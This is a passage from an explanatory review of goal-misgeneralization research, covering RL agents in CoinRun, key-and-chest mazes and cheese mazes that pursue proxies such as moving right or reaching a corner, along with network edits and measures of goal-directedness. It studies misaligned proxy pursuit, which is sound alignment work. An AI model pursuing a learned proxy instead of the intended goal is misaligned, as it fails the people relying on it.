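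Langosco and colleagues used the version of CoinRun in Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. They trained a PPO agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only source of reward. It always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to a random accessible place. The agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin on the way. Ten training runs with different random seeds produced consistent behaviour.

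The agent saw one image at a time and had no memory, so it could not have gone back for a coin that had left the screen. But a lack of memory doesn't explain the result, because when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an agent that had memory, it also ran to the end and typically ignored the coin.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by measuring how an agent would do with an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin less often than an invisible one would be missed, so the coin may have had some influence on it. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to their agent, which then earned almost the same reward as before, so any attraction to the coin was probably weak.

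Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, compared a trained agent with a baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. On 50,000 levels with moved coins, the trained agent collected 59.13% of the coins and the baseline collected 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards could easily explain the difference.

The crude rule's score also shows that a coin count is a weak measure of skill. The rule did not respond to hazards, yet it reached the coin in more than half the levels. It may have reached the end of the level less often, because many of the moved coins were closer to the start than in training.

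The agent's behaviour at the end of a level is more informative. In one example, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it, whereas an agent pursuing the coin would have turned round.

### A few exceptions in training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Moving the coin in only 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, made the agents much less likely to run past it at test time, and larger shares, up to 20%, helped further. An agent that runs past the coin in one of these levels gets no reward, so even a few such levels reward it for responding to the coin itself.

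Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent could then collect coins anywhere in the test levels. An agent of this kind can therefore learn to find moved coins without training on every position, which supports calling the original failure goal misgeneralization rather than a lack of ability.

These results show which goal an agent learns, but not how persistently it pursues a proxy once it has learned one, because the agents whose training included exceptions had mostly learned to go for the coin.

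### The permeable wall

Since the coin always lay beside the end wall, the agent could also have learned to go to the wall. On ordinary levels this looks the same as moving right, because the wall stops the character either way. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by letting the character walk through the wall:

| Possible goal | At a solid end wall, with the coin behind | At a permeable end wall |
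|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Turns back | Turns back |
| Go to the wall | Stays there | Stays there, or returns after passing through |
| Move right | Keeps pushing against it | Walks through and continues |

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and walked through it every time, so the true rate is very likely above 97%. These results rule out the wall as the policy's target and fit the jumping that Armstrong and colleagues saw at the solid wall.

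"Move right" is still a loose description. The agent may be heading for some place far to the right, or it may press right unless it has to avoid a hazard. If the way right required a detour to the left, an agent heading for a place might take it, while one that presses right by default would get stuck. The permeable wall can't distinguish the two because it removes an obstacle instead of adding one.

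### A value estimate that favours the wall

PPO trains the policy together with a value estimator, which predicts how much reward is still to come. In Langosco and colleagues' agent, both used the same image-processing network and split only near the output. During training, the estimates help judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. For a single step, the comparison is

advantage = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

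where r is the reward for the step, V(s) and V(s′) are the estimates before and after it, and γ is the discount factor, here 0.999. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Once training ends, the policy chooses actions without consulting the estimate.

The researchers compared the estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the character was just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The policy then moved the character through the wall, away from the position with the highest estimate.

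Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy and the estimator learned different proxies, and call the policy's proxy a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". It may be clearer to call the estimator's error a mistaken prediction. In training, a character beside the wall had passed the hazards and was about to get 10 points, so a high estimate there was correct. Distance alone hardly matters, since a certain reward of 10 points is still worth about 9 from 100 steps away. The estimator had learned to treat being beside the wall as a sign that reward was near, and this sign was reliable until the coin moved.

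It is hard to attribute a single goal to the agent. Its actions suggest that its goal is to move right, but its estimates of future reward are highest beside the wall. Training never required its actions and estimates to agree beyond the wall, because the character could not go there. A tester who looked only at the estimates would have wrongly predicted in all 114 cases that the agent would stop at the wall.

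The disagreement could also matter if the agent went on learning. Suppose the estimate is 9 beside the wall and 4 just beyond it. Walking through then has an advantage of 0 + 0.999 × 4 − 9, or about −5, so further training would at first discourage it. The agent might start staying at the wall, but it would get no reward there either, so the high estimate would gradually fall. A goal that looks stable while the agent's weights are frozen could therefore change soon after learning resumes.

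### New levels with familiar hazards

The test levels had new layouts, so the agent could not have been repeating a memorized series of jumps. But the hazards were the same kinds it had learned to get past in training while moving right. Moving right also needs no route-finding. The agent can do well with one fixed direction and a way of avoiding hazards, whereas even the compass from the seven-by-seven grid needs its target's location.

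CoinRun therefore shows an agent pursuing a proxy past familiar obstacles in new arrangements. Familiar hazards still sometimes stopped it. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues show, the standard agent stayed on the left and would not go near some monsters, so it reached neither the coin nor the end. Changes in appearance can also make the agent less capable. In slides about their work, Langosco and colleagues use a change in image contrast as their example of a capability failure in CoinRun. An unfamiliar kind of barrier might cause similar trouble, since the agent would first have to recognize it as something to avoid.

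Other studies have come close to a harder test. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) trained agents with only half of the game's visual themes, which include the look of the moving obstacles. But the coin stayed on the right, so an agent that moved right would have done as well as one that sought the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) moved the coin, but to study whether an agent should ask an expert for help in unusual situations.

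According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's CoinRun tests the adaptability of reinforcement learning agents*, the CoinRun-Platforms variant scatters several coins across a level, so agents sometimes have to backtrack to the left. Agents trained on this variant, so backtracking was a practised skill rather than a response to something new.

Armstrong and colleagues produced an agent that turned back for the coin even though the game had never rewarded it for doing so. Their method, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, compared images from the new levels with those from training and produced two candidate goals: reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one example image of each. After 100,000 more steps of training towards the coin, the agent collected 71.70% of the moved coins, and it went back for the coin where the standard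 agent kept jumping at the wall.

That extra training was only 0.05% as long as the standard agent's 200 million steps, which suggests that the agent already had most of the skills needed to turn back. The result still doesn't show whether an agent would turn back for a proxy, because this one did so for the intended goal. A test of the proxy would have to block the path to the right so that the agent could get past only by first moving left. A pocket that opens to the left, like the U-shaped barrier on the grid, would do this. An agent that got stuck in the pocket might still have the proxy but lack the means to pursue it. If an agent backed out and went round, that would be much stronger evidence of goal pursuit than any CoinRun agent has given so far.

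Researchers could already build a similar test with *C-Procgen* (2023), which gives them direct control over more than 200 settings across the 16 Procgen games, including the agent's speed and jumping ability. Weaker jumps could turn some familiar gaps into barriers that the agent had never had to go around. No published test seems to have combined a proxy goal in CoinRun with either an unfamiliar kind of barrier or a forced move to the left.

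### Keys and chests

Another agent in Langosco and colleagues' study had to find its way around walls while pursuing a proxy. Its mazes contained keys and locked chests, and each chest it opened earned a reward and used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test reversed this ratio, so at least half the keys were useless.

The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this goal was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it received rewards. Unlike the right-hand end in CoinRun, keys were an imperfect proxy even in training, because a key earned nothing until the agent took it to a chest.

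*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the task on a 13 by 13 grid and changed the proportion of keys to chests. With three keys and ten chests, the agent needs every key to open the maximum of three chests. With ten keys and three chests, the maximum is still three, so seven keys are surplus. An agent that values keys for their own sake will usually make long detours to get them, which delays opening the chests.

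Such a delay loses little training reward. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a 50-step detour lowers the value of a later chest by only about 5%. The agent had also never had surplus keys in training, so it could have been pursuing chests with a mistaken rule that every key is worth fetching. Both explanations predict the same detours, and in both the agent pursues keys it no longer needs.

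The mazes required more navigation than CoinRun, but their walls were still an ordinary part of training. Langosco and colleagues also don't compare the agent's key collecting with that of an agent moving at random, which would pick up some surplus keys by accident. This comparison matters because they adapted the task from Heist, a Procgen game. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) found that its agents' scores on new Heist levels were not distinguishable from chance. That result doesn't carry over directly, because the adapted game's rules and the agents were different. The same paper found that a policy could score 5.1 times chance when the tester sampled its actions by probability, but below chance when the tester always took the most probable action. A test of proxy pursuit should therefore report a random baseline and how the agent's actions were chosen.

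The top right-hand corner of the screen displays the keys the agent already has, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them while a chest remained unopened. No path leads to those keys, so a policy that searched for a route would have found none and could have gone to the chest instead. In these episodes, the agent kept pursuing its proxy even when the pursuit failed.

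## The maze agent that learned to go to the corner

The CoinRun agent could pursue its proxy by heading in one direction, but Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent that had to find its way through a maze to reach its proxy. The agent, drawn as a mouse, earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere in new mazes, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

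In further training runs, they weakened the link between the cheese and the corner by placing the cheese at random within a region at the top right, which ranged in size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer guaranteed the cheese. This may be because an agent trained with a small region can earn nearly the full reward by heading there first and looking for the cheese once it is close, so it has little reason to learn anything else.

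In another version, the proxy was colour. The agent was trained to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. This count excludes mazes where the agent could reach the gem only by going through the red line.

### Cheese or corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the agent trained with a five-by-five region. The agent is a network with 3.5 million adjustable weights, and it trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. It sees an image of the whole maze at every step and has no memory of earlier steps.

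The researchers ran the agent in 10,000 randomly chosen mazes. They kept only mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split, and discarded those with the cheese inside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs.

This agent usually got the cheese, even though it is a standard example of goal misgeneralization. During training it had to find cheese within a small area, and that skill evidently extended somewhat beyond it. Agents trained with regions one or two squares wide did not pursue cheese outside the top right five-by-five squares. The 71.4% may also include runs in which the agent headed for the corner first and came across the cheese later, since the researchers recorded whether it reached the cheese but not which way it first turned.

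Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome from the maze alone, using logistic regression. This method estimates the probability p that the agent reaches the cheese from a weighted sum of features:

log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

The x's are three distances and the b's are fitted weights. All three distance weights were negative, so the agent was less likely to reach cheese that was further away by any of these measures. The researchers fitted the weights on 80% of the runs, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with ten different splits. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent gets the cheese. This is a little over a third fewer errors.

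| Feature | Accuracy using only this feature | Accuracy using only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | 76.1% | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most for whether the agent finds the cheese. In a comment with heatmaps of the data, monte m also describes a clear relationship between this distance and the chance of finding the cheese, with perfect performance inside the training region, but adds that this isn't direct evidence of causality.

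### Straight-line distance

The last feature in the table, straight-line distance, is the most interesting for detour tests. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps from the decision square in two mazes, but in one of them it is just behind a wall, three squares away in a straight line. If the agent's choice depended only on how soon it could reach the cheese, it should treat the two mazes alike. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance still helped predict the outcome when the regression also included the number of steps. They concluded that seeing the cheese nearby makes the agent more likely to pursue it.

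If they are right, the agent chooses its target partly by straight-line distance, ignoring walls, as the compass in the grid example would. It still needs something better than a compass to get there. The number of steps to the target also matters. In one pair of mazes the researchers show, the straight-line distances are the same but the path to the cheese is longer in the second maze, and the agent is far less likely to go to the cheese there.

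But the evidence for the straight-line effect is fairly weak. Leaving this feature out lowers the accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven mazes in a test set of roughly 1,050. The features are also strongly correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Mini and colleagues say the sign of this weight never changed when they varied the data and the set of features. But the weight is positive (0.523) in their table for a regression on six features and negative (−0.516) in the one for three features. The discrepancy may be a misprint.

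They also looked at 13 agents trained with regions 3 to 15 squares wide, using about 550 mazes for each. The weight for straight-line distance to the decision square was negative in nine agents, zero in three and positive in one, while the weights for the other two features were negative in all 13. The researchers say they are more cautious about straight-line distance than about the number of steps, though they suspect that both influence the agent. In an earlier analysis, Peli and Alex, who co-wrote the paper, found strong evidence for two features and weak evidence for a third, and dismissed a fourth as a statistical artifact.

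### Finding the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues interpret the agent as having several goals and pursuing different ones depending on the maze. To look for these goals inside the network, they examined a layer about halfway through. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. They looked at these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and picked out eleven channels in which high values followed the cheese's position.

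The researchers tested the channels by replacing their values with values from other mazes. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference, while values from a maze with the cheese somewhere else should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese's position differed, and in 11% when it was the same.

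The 40% is stronger than it may look, because the new position often calls for the same turn as the old one. The 11% shows that the channels also carry something else. A second measurement, on 30 mazes, gave a smaller contrast. The researchers averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
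|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this is somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. They also note that an average over all squares can't distinguish many small changes from a few at important junctions.

In another experiment, they recorded the layer's activity at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and subtracted the difference from the network's activity as the agent moved through the maze. Across 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A difference recorded in one maze also worked in another, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

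Adding the difference instead of subtracting it did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese. This suggests that the activity mostly represents where the cheese is, not how strongly the agent is drawn to it. If the activity set the strength of the attraction, increasing it should have made the agent reach the cheese more often, since the agent missed it in more than a quarter of the earlier runs.

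This also makes it less likely that the agent goes to the corner because it fails to notice the cheese. Channels halfway through the network can track cheese that lies well outside the training region. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, examined the last image-processing layer and found many channels that each stand for a direction to move. When the cheese was in the training region, following these directions led to it. When it was elsewhere, they often led to the top right instead. The network may therefore register the cheese correctly but fail to use that information when it chooses a direction.

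### Redirecting the agent with one number

Mini and colleagues edited a layer that holds 32,768 numbers for each image. They set one of these numbers, in a channel that tracks the cheese, to a high value (+5.5). The agent then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

Banino and colleagues had also sent an agent to a false goal by changing its internal code, but in an open arena, whereas the maze agent had to follow corridors. Editing the Sokoban network's plan changed the route itself. Here the researchers changed only the apparent position of the cheese, and the network found the route there.

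The agent sometimes ignored the edited position, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. The edit was less successful in larger mazes and for positions further from the path between the start and the top right corner. On average, though, it still raised the probability of the correct moves at every distance from that path. The researchers had chosen the strength of the edit by trying different values on a single maze.

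To compare edits, they calculated how probable the agent found each move on the shortest path to the chosen square, and took the geometric mean over the path's t moves:

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, the average over all target squares was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all eleven. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also help the agent find cheese.

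These figures are not success rates. Suppose a path has 20 moves, and the agent gives a probability of 0.99 to 19 of them but 0.01 to the correct turn at a junction. The path scores 0.79, even though the agent will almost always go the wrong way at the junction. The share of runs in which the agent reached the edited position would have been easier to interpret.

### Mazes without loops

The main limitation for a detour test is that exactly one path joins any two places in these mazes. The game builds them with Kruskal's algorithm. It starts with every cell walled off from its neighbours, goes through the walls in random order, and removes a wall only if the cells on either side are not already connected.

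A three-by-three maze has 12 inner walls, and the algorithm removes eight of them to connect the nine cells. Closing any one of these openings cuts the maze in two. If the opening was on the way to the corner, the agent can't get there, however well it plans.

The experiments with new mazes therefore test whether the agent can follow a route it has never seen, but not whether it can find another route when one closes. This is still a harder test than CoinRun. The only path to the corner may lead away from it for a while, and the agent has to avoid dead ends that point toward it, so the compass would get stuck in many of these mazes.

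Finding the way is also easier when there are no loops. One simple method is to repeatedly fill in every dead end that isn't the start or the target, until only the path between them is left. A network that processes an image in many layers could learn something like this, although nobody has shown that this one does. With this method, the network would never have to compare a short route with a long one, as an agent must in a blocked-route test with several alternatives.

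We also don't know how reliably this agent reaches the corner, because Mini and colleagues report how often it got the cheese but not how many of the other runs ended at the corner. In some mazes it went to neither, and in one of their examples it stopped short of the corner.

A researcher could turn these mazes into a blocked-route test by removing one extra wall, which would create a single loop and give some pairs of places a second route. If the shorter way to the corner ran along one side of the loop, closing that side would leave a longer way open. The agent has no memory, so its choice at each step would depend only on the current maze, not on when the block appeared. But the loop would be new to the agent, so the researcher would first have to check that it could still reach the corner with no block in place.

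### Measuring pursuit of the proxy

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* trained agents in mazes that do have loops. Each maze is a 13-by-13 grid in which every square has a 25% chance of being a wall. On average, this leaves about 127 open squares and 176 links between neighbouring open squares. A maze with 127 open squares and no loops would have at most 126 links, so most of these mazes offer several routes to the same place.

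The study used three environments. In each, the intended goal and the proxy lead to similar behaviour in ordinary levels and different behaviour in test levels:

| Environment | Ordinary levels | Test levels | Measure of proxy pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reaching the corner |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Reaching the dish |
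| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Average number of keys held |

The researchers mixed test levels into the training and varied their share from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, agents in the corner and keys environments pursued the proxy until test levels made up around 10% of the total. In the dish environment, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

The alternative they studied trains agents on the levels where they fall furthest short. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the difference between the best possible value and the value the policy achieves:

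regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

The maximum is over all possible policies π′. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and worth one point. With the study's discount factor of 0.999, the best possible value is about 0.98. An agent that goes to the corner and stays there gets nothing, so its regret is also about 0.98. If only 1% of levels are like this, ignoring the cheese lowers the agent's average score by less than 0.01 points per level, and standard training does little to discourage it. Minimax-regret training is designed to minimize the largest regret, so it keeps presenting high-regret levels until the agent stops ignoring the cheese.

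In the corner environment, all the regret-based methods prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of levels were test levels, and some did so with fewer. The most advanced method, which combined edited copies of difficult levels with an exact calculation of the best possible value, was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of test levels the researchers tried. But designers usually can't calculate the best value exactly. In the keys environment, the same method did worse than standard training when it had to estimate that value from the agent's past results.

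The study also measured how well the agents pursued the proxy, which neither Langosco and colleagues nor Mini and colleagues did for the corner. Its graphs show that agents that earned little of the intended reward on test levels reached the corner or the dish more often, or held more keys. Nearly all the agents also did well on ordinary levels. Together, these results show that the agents scored low on test levels mostly because they competently pursued the proxy, not because they got lost.

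The dish result depends partly on how the researchers presented the level. They gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, to encourage it to learn the proxy. When they gave it one copy of each, even standard training was fairly robust with very few test levels. The agent still pursued the proxy, but the 1% threshold is weak evidence of how easily an agent would learn one without that encouragement.

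### Corners the agent can't reach

In the corner environment, many test levels block the proxy by accident. The corner square is always open in ordinary levels because the cheese is there, but in test levels it has the usual 25% chance of being a wall. Even when it is open, walls may cut it off from the agent. The cheese was unreachable in about 18% of ordinary levels, and a similar rate here would mean the agent could reach the corner in only about 60% of test levels (0.75 × 0.82). In the rest, even an agent that always headed for the corner would get no proxy reward.

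The study doesn't report separately what agents did in these levels. An agent that pursues the corner might wait as close to it as possible, or it might go for the cheese instead. Going for the cheese would suggest that the cheese still attracts it when the corner is out of reach. These levels can't show whether the agent would take a detour to the corner, since no path leads there.

Other levels come closer to a detour test. Reaching the cheese ends the episode, so when the cheese lies on the shortest path to the corner, an agent can reach the corner only by going around it. The loops often make this possible. In training, the cheese was almost always in the corner, so cheese in the middle of the path would be a fairly new kind of obstacle. An agent that went around the cheese would give clear evidence of pursuing the corner. An agent that walked into it would be harder to interpret, because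 it might be pursuing the cheese, or it might be pursuing the corner without having learned that cheese elsewhere also ends the episode.

None of these maze studies deliberately blocks one route to a learned proxy while leaving another open. The random-wall mazes would make such a test fairly easy to build. A researcher could choose an agent that reliably goes to the corner, find levels with two separate routes there, and wall off the shorter one. Comparing the number of arrivals before and after would show how often the agent found the other route. The researcher would also need levels where the remaining route first leads away from the corner, to distinguish an agent that searches for a route from one that just heads toward the corner.

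## Whether a passed test supports ascribing a goal

Suppose a researcher closes the shorter way to the corner in a maze with loops, and the agent takes the longer way round. A sceptic could accept the result and still deny that reaching the corner is the agent's goal. The argument would go like this:

1. Training on varied layouts produces a function from observations to actions.
2. Such a function can extend to layouts similar to those in training.
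3. The tests that agents have passed used similar layouts.
4. Ascribing a goal therefore adds nothing to our predictions of what the agent will do.

The first premise is true of any trained policy, including one that searches for a route, so it doesn't count against ascribing a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So even a reactive policy can be easiest to describe in terms of a goal.

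The second premise is also true, but it leaves open how the function extends. We can know that a policy will do something sensible on a similar layout without knowing whether it resembles the compass or the search, which behaved differently only at the U-shaped barrier.

The third premise is mostly right. CoinRun's new levels had familiar hazards, and the wall that appeared in Sokoban was an ordinary one. Exceptions include the Animal-AI agents that got past some unfamiliar barriers, but those agents were pursuing the intended goal. The premise is about the tests so far, and a better test could make it false.

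Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. To predict an agent's moves, we need some description of its function, and a goal may be the shortest one available. On the seven-by-seven grid, listing one of four actions for each of the 48 squares other than the target takes 96 bits, and a new layout of walls may need a new list. Naming the target takes less than six bits. The goal description also needs a method for finding routes, which might take several hundred bits to write out. But the same method works for every layout, while lists for ten layouts would take 960 bits.

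This reply is weaker when the alternative is a short rule that doesn't mention a goal. "Press right unless there is a hazard" is about as short as "get as far right as possible", and both predict that the CoinRun agent will walk through the permeable wall. Whether ascribing a goal adds anything therefore depends on which other descriptions it is compared with.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" by how it responds to inputs and an "agent" by what it is trying to achieve. Each class contains many possible systems, and each system gives some probability to the actions the researchers observed. Averaging over a class gives M(agent) or M(device). If the two classes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

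P(agent | actions) = M(agent) / [M(agent) + M(device)]

The experiment used a small grid world with four coloured balloons as possible goals. A device chose its move based on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion fixed rules. An agent took a shortest path to one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each class, device or agent, gave to the observed moves, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

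| Observed behaviour | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

In the third row, the difference of about 6.9 means that the path was roughly 940 times as probable for the agents as for the devices. The inefficient path also counts as an agent's, because a device would have been unlikely to get to a balloon that was so hard to reach.

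The result depends on which kinds of agent the researchers include in the comparison. In one example from Orseau and colleagues, the system headed for one balloon and then switched to another. Agents with a fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than the devices' 64.5 (lower is better). When the researchers allowed agents to switch goals, the agents' score improved to 30.3 and the verdict changed from device to agent.

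Langosco and colleagues use the same comparison to define goal misgeneralization formally. The policy must earn little reward in the test, and the agent class must on average give its behaviour a higher probability than the device class does. They worked out four examples on a grid of 20 by 20 squares:

| Behaviour | Agents | Devices | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
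| Goes to the old place after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets lost when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

These paths come from simple rules, not from trained networks. The path in the second row, for example, is a shortest path to the goal's old square. The table shows that the calculation can separate behaviours designed to differ, but it isn't evidence about any particular network.

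In the third row, the lost policy moved at random for up to 50 steps unless it came across its memorized path. Guessing 50 moves among four directions gives a score of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, so the devices did about as well as guessing. The low probability of being an agent means only that the agent class did slightly worse than the devices, not that the researchers found a rule that explains the behaviour.

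More importantly, the devices could detect only the kind of cell in front of them, while the agents had access to their position. This excluded the lookup table, which could produce the path in the second row exactly from any starting square. Adding the table to the comparison might not change the result for a single path, because its prediction on each new square would be a guess. But over many paths to the same place, it would predict the moves increasingly well, and the advantage of the goal description would shrink. Distinguishing the two would then require new walls.

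Allowing every possible device creates the opposite problem. Orseau and colleagues consider a class containing all computer programs, with shorter programs more probable. One of those programs is an interpreter that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the interpreter's length to the description. The goal description's advantage over the device description therefore can't exceed that fixed amount, however much behaviour we observe. They suggest weakening this effect by also penalizing programs that take a long time to run.

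With very limited devices, almost any competent behaviour looks like an agent's, and with unlimited ones the distinction between agents and devices nearly disappears. No choice between these extremes is neutral. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency observer-relative. Langosco and colleagues add that a sensible set of possible goals is hard to choose and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

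### Predictive gain

A more modest comparison uses one stated goal and one stated rival. The predictive gain of the goal over n new choices is

gain = Σ [ln p(aᵢ | goal) − ln p(aᵢ | rival)]

where aᵢ is the action the agent took at choice i. The rival is a description of the responses the agent learned in training. A positive gain means that the goal predicted the new behaviour better.

Suppose an agent makes 20 independent choices. Each time, the goal description assigns a probability of 0.9 to the action the agent takes, and the rival description assigns it 0.7. The likelihood ratio is (0.9/0.7)²⁰, or about 150, which corresponds to a gain of 5.0. Someone who thought the two descriptions equally likely beforehand should now favour the goal description by about 150 to one.

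The same 20 choices would favour the goal description over a coin toss by about 127,000 to one, but most of that evidence only shows that the agent isn't acting at random, which the rival also predicts. Even two mistakes lower the ratio sharply. If there are only two options and the agent takes the predicted one 18 times out of 20, the number the goal description leads us to expect, the ratio against the rival falls from 150 to about 10.

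This calculation also requires the choices to be independent. Twenty steps along one corridor involve only one real choice, at the junction where the agent entered it. Twenty runs of a deterministic agent in the same level also count as only one run.

Testers gain more from choosing levels where the goal and the rival explanation predict different actions than from adding similar levels. If the rival gives the agent's action a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.7, five correct predictions are enough for a likelihood ratio of about 1,800.

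### Two measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a related measure that compares a goal with random choice. They build a model that pursues the goal with some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. They then choose the level that best predicts the system's behaviour. For k possible actions at each decision, the score is

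MEG = Σ E[ln p(a | goal model) − ln(1/k)]

where E is the average over what the system actually does. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best goal model also assigns this move a probability of 0.8. The model's average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

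But a mouse with a reflex to turn towards cheese would get the same scores. When MEG is 0.19, assuming that the mouse wants the cheese predicts its behaviour no better than the rule "turns to the side with the cheese 80% of the time". MEG measures the evidence against random behaviour, so a high score doesn't rule out a simple response. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because MEG doesn't depend on whether the system achieves the goal or its opposite.

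MEG also can't distinguish a proxy from the intended goal where the two coincide. If the cheese is always in the corner, an agent that reaches the corner also gets the cheese, so both goals get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues note that their measure applies only to the situations in which they observe the system. They suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave that for future work.

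A low score is ambiguous too, because an agent may pursue a goal but lack the ability to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability by comparing an agent's result with the best result its capabilities would allow:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its capabilities − random result)

For example, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. To estimate its ability, the researchers first asked it only to measure blocks, then simulated how tall a tower it could build with measurements of that quality. Suppose the towers average 15 cm with random choice, 18 cm in the simulation and 17 cm when the model builds them. The model has then achieved 2 cm of a possible 3 cm improvement over random choice, so its goal-directedness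 (GD) is two thirds.

Most models failed to use their full abilities on at least some tasks. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and conversation length didn't explain the drop. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't describe current models, but the method still applies.

Two of the tasks involved perturbations. In one, the environment forced deviations by replacing 20% of the model's actions with random ones, and sometimes added irrelevant text. No model did this task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high once the researchers allowed for their abilities. In the other, a tower collapsed partway through building, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models' readiness to rebuild roughly matched their GD scores, except for the Gemini models.

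The correction assumes that a model tries harder on small tasks than on large ones, since otherwise the small tasks would underestimate its ability. It also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that pursued another goal could get a low GD score even if it used its abilities fully. A test of proxy pursuit would need the same correction for the proxy, based on separate evidence that the agent could reach it.

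### Choosing environments that separate goals

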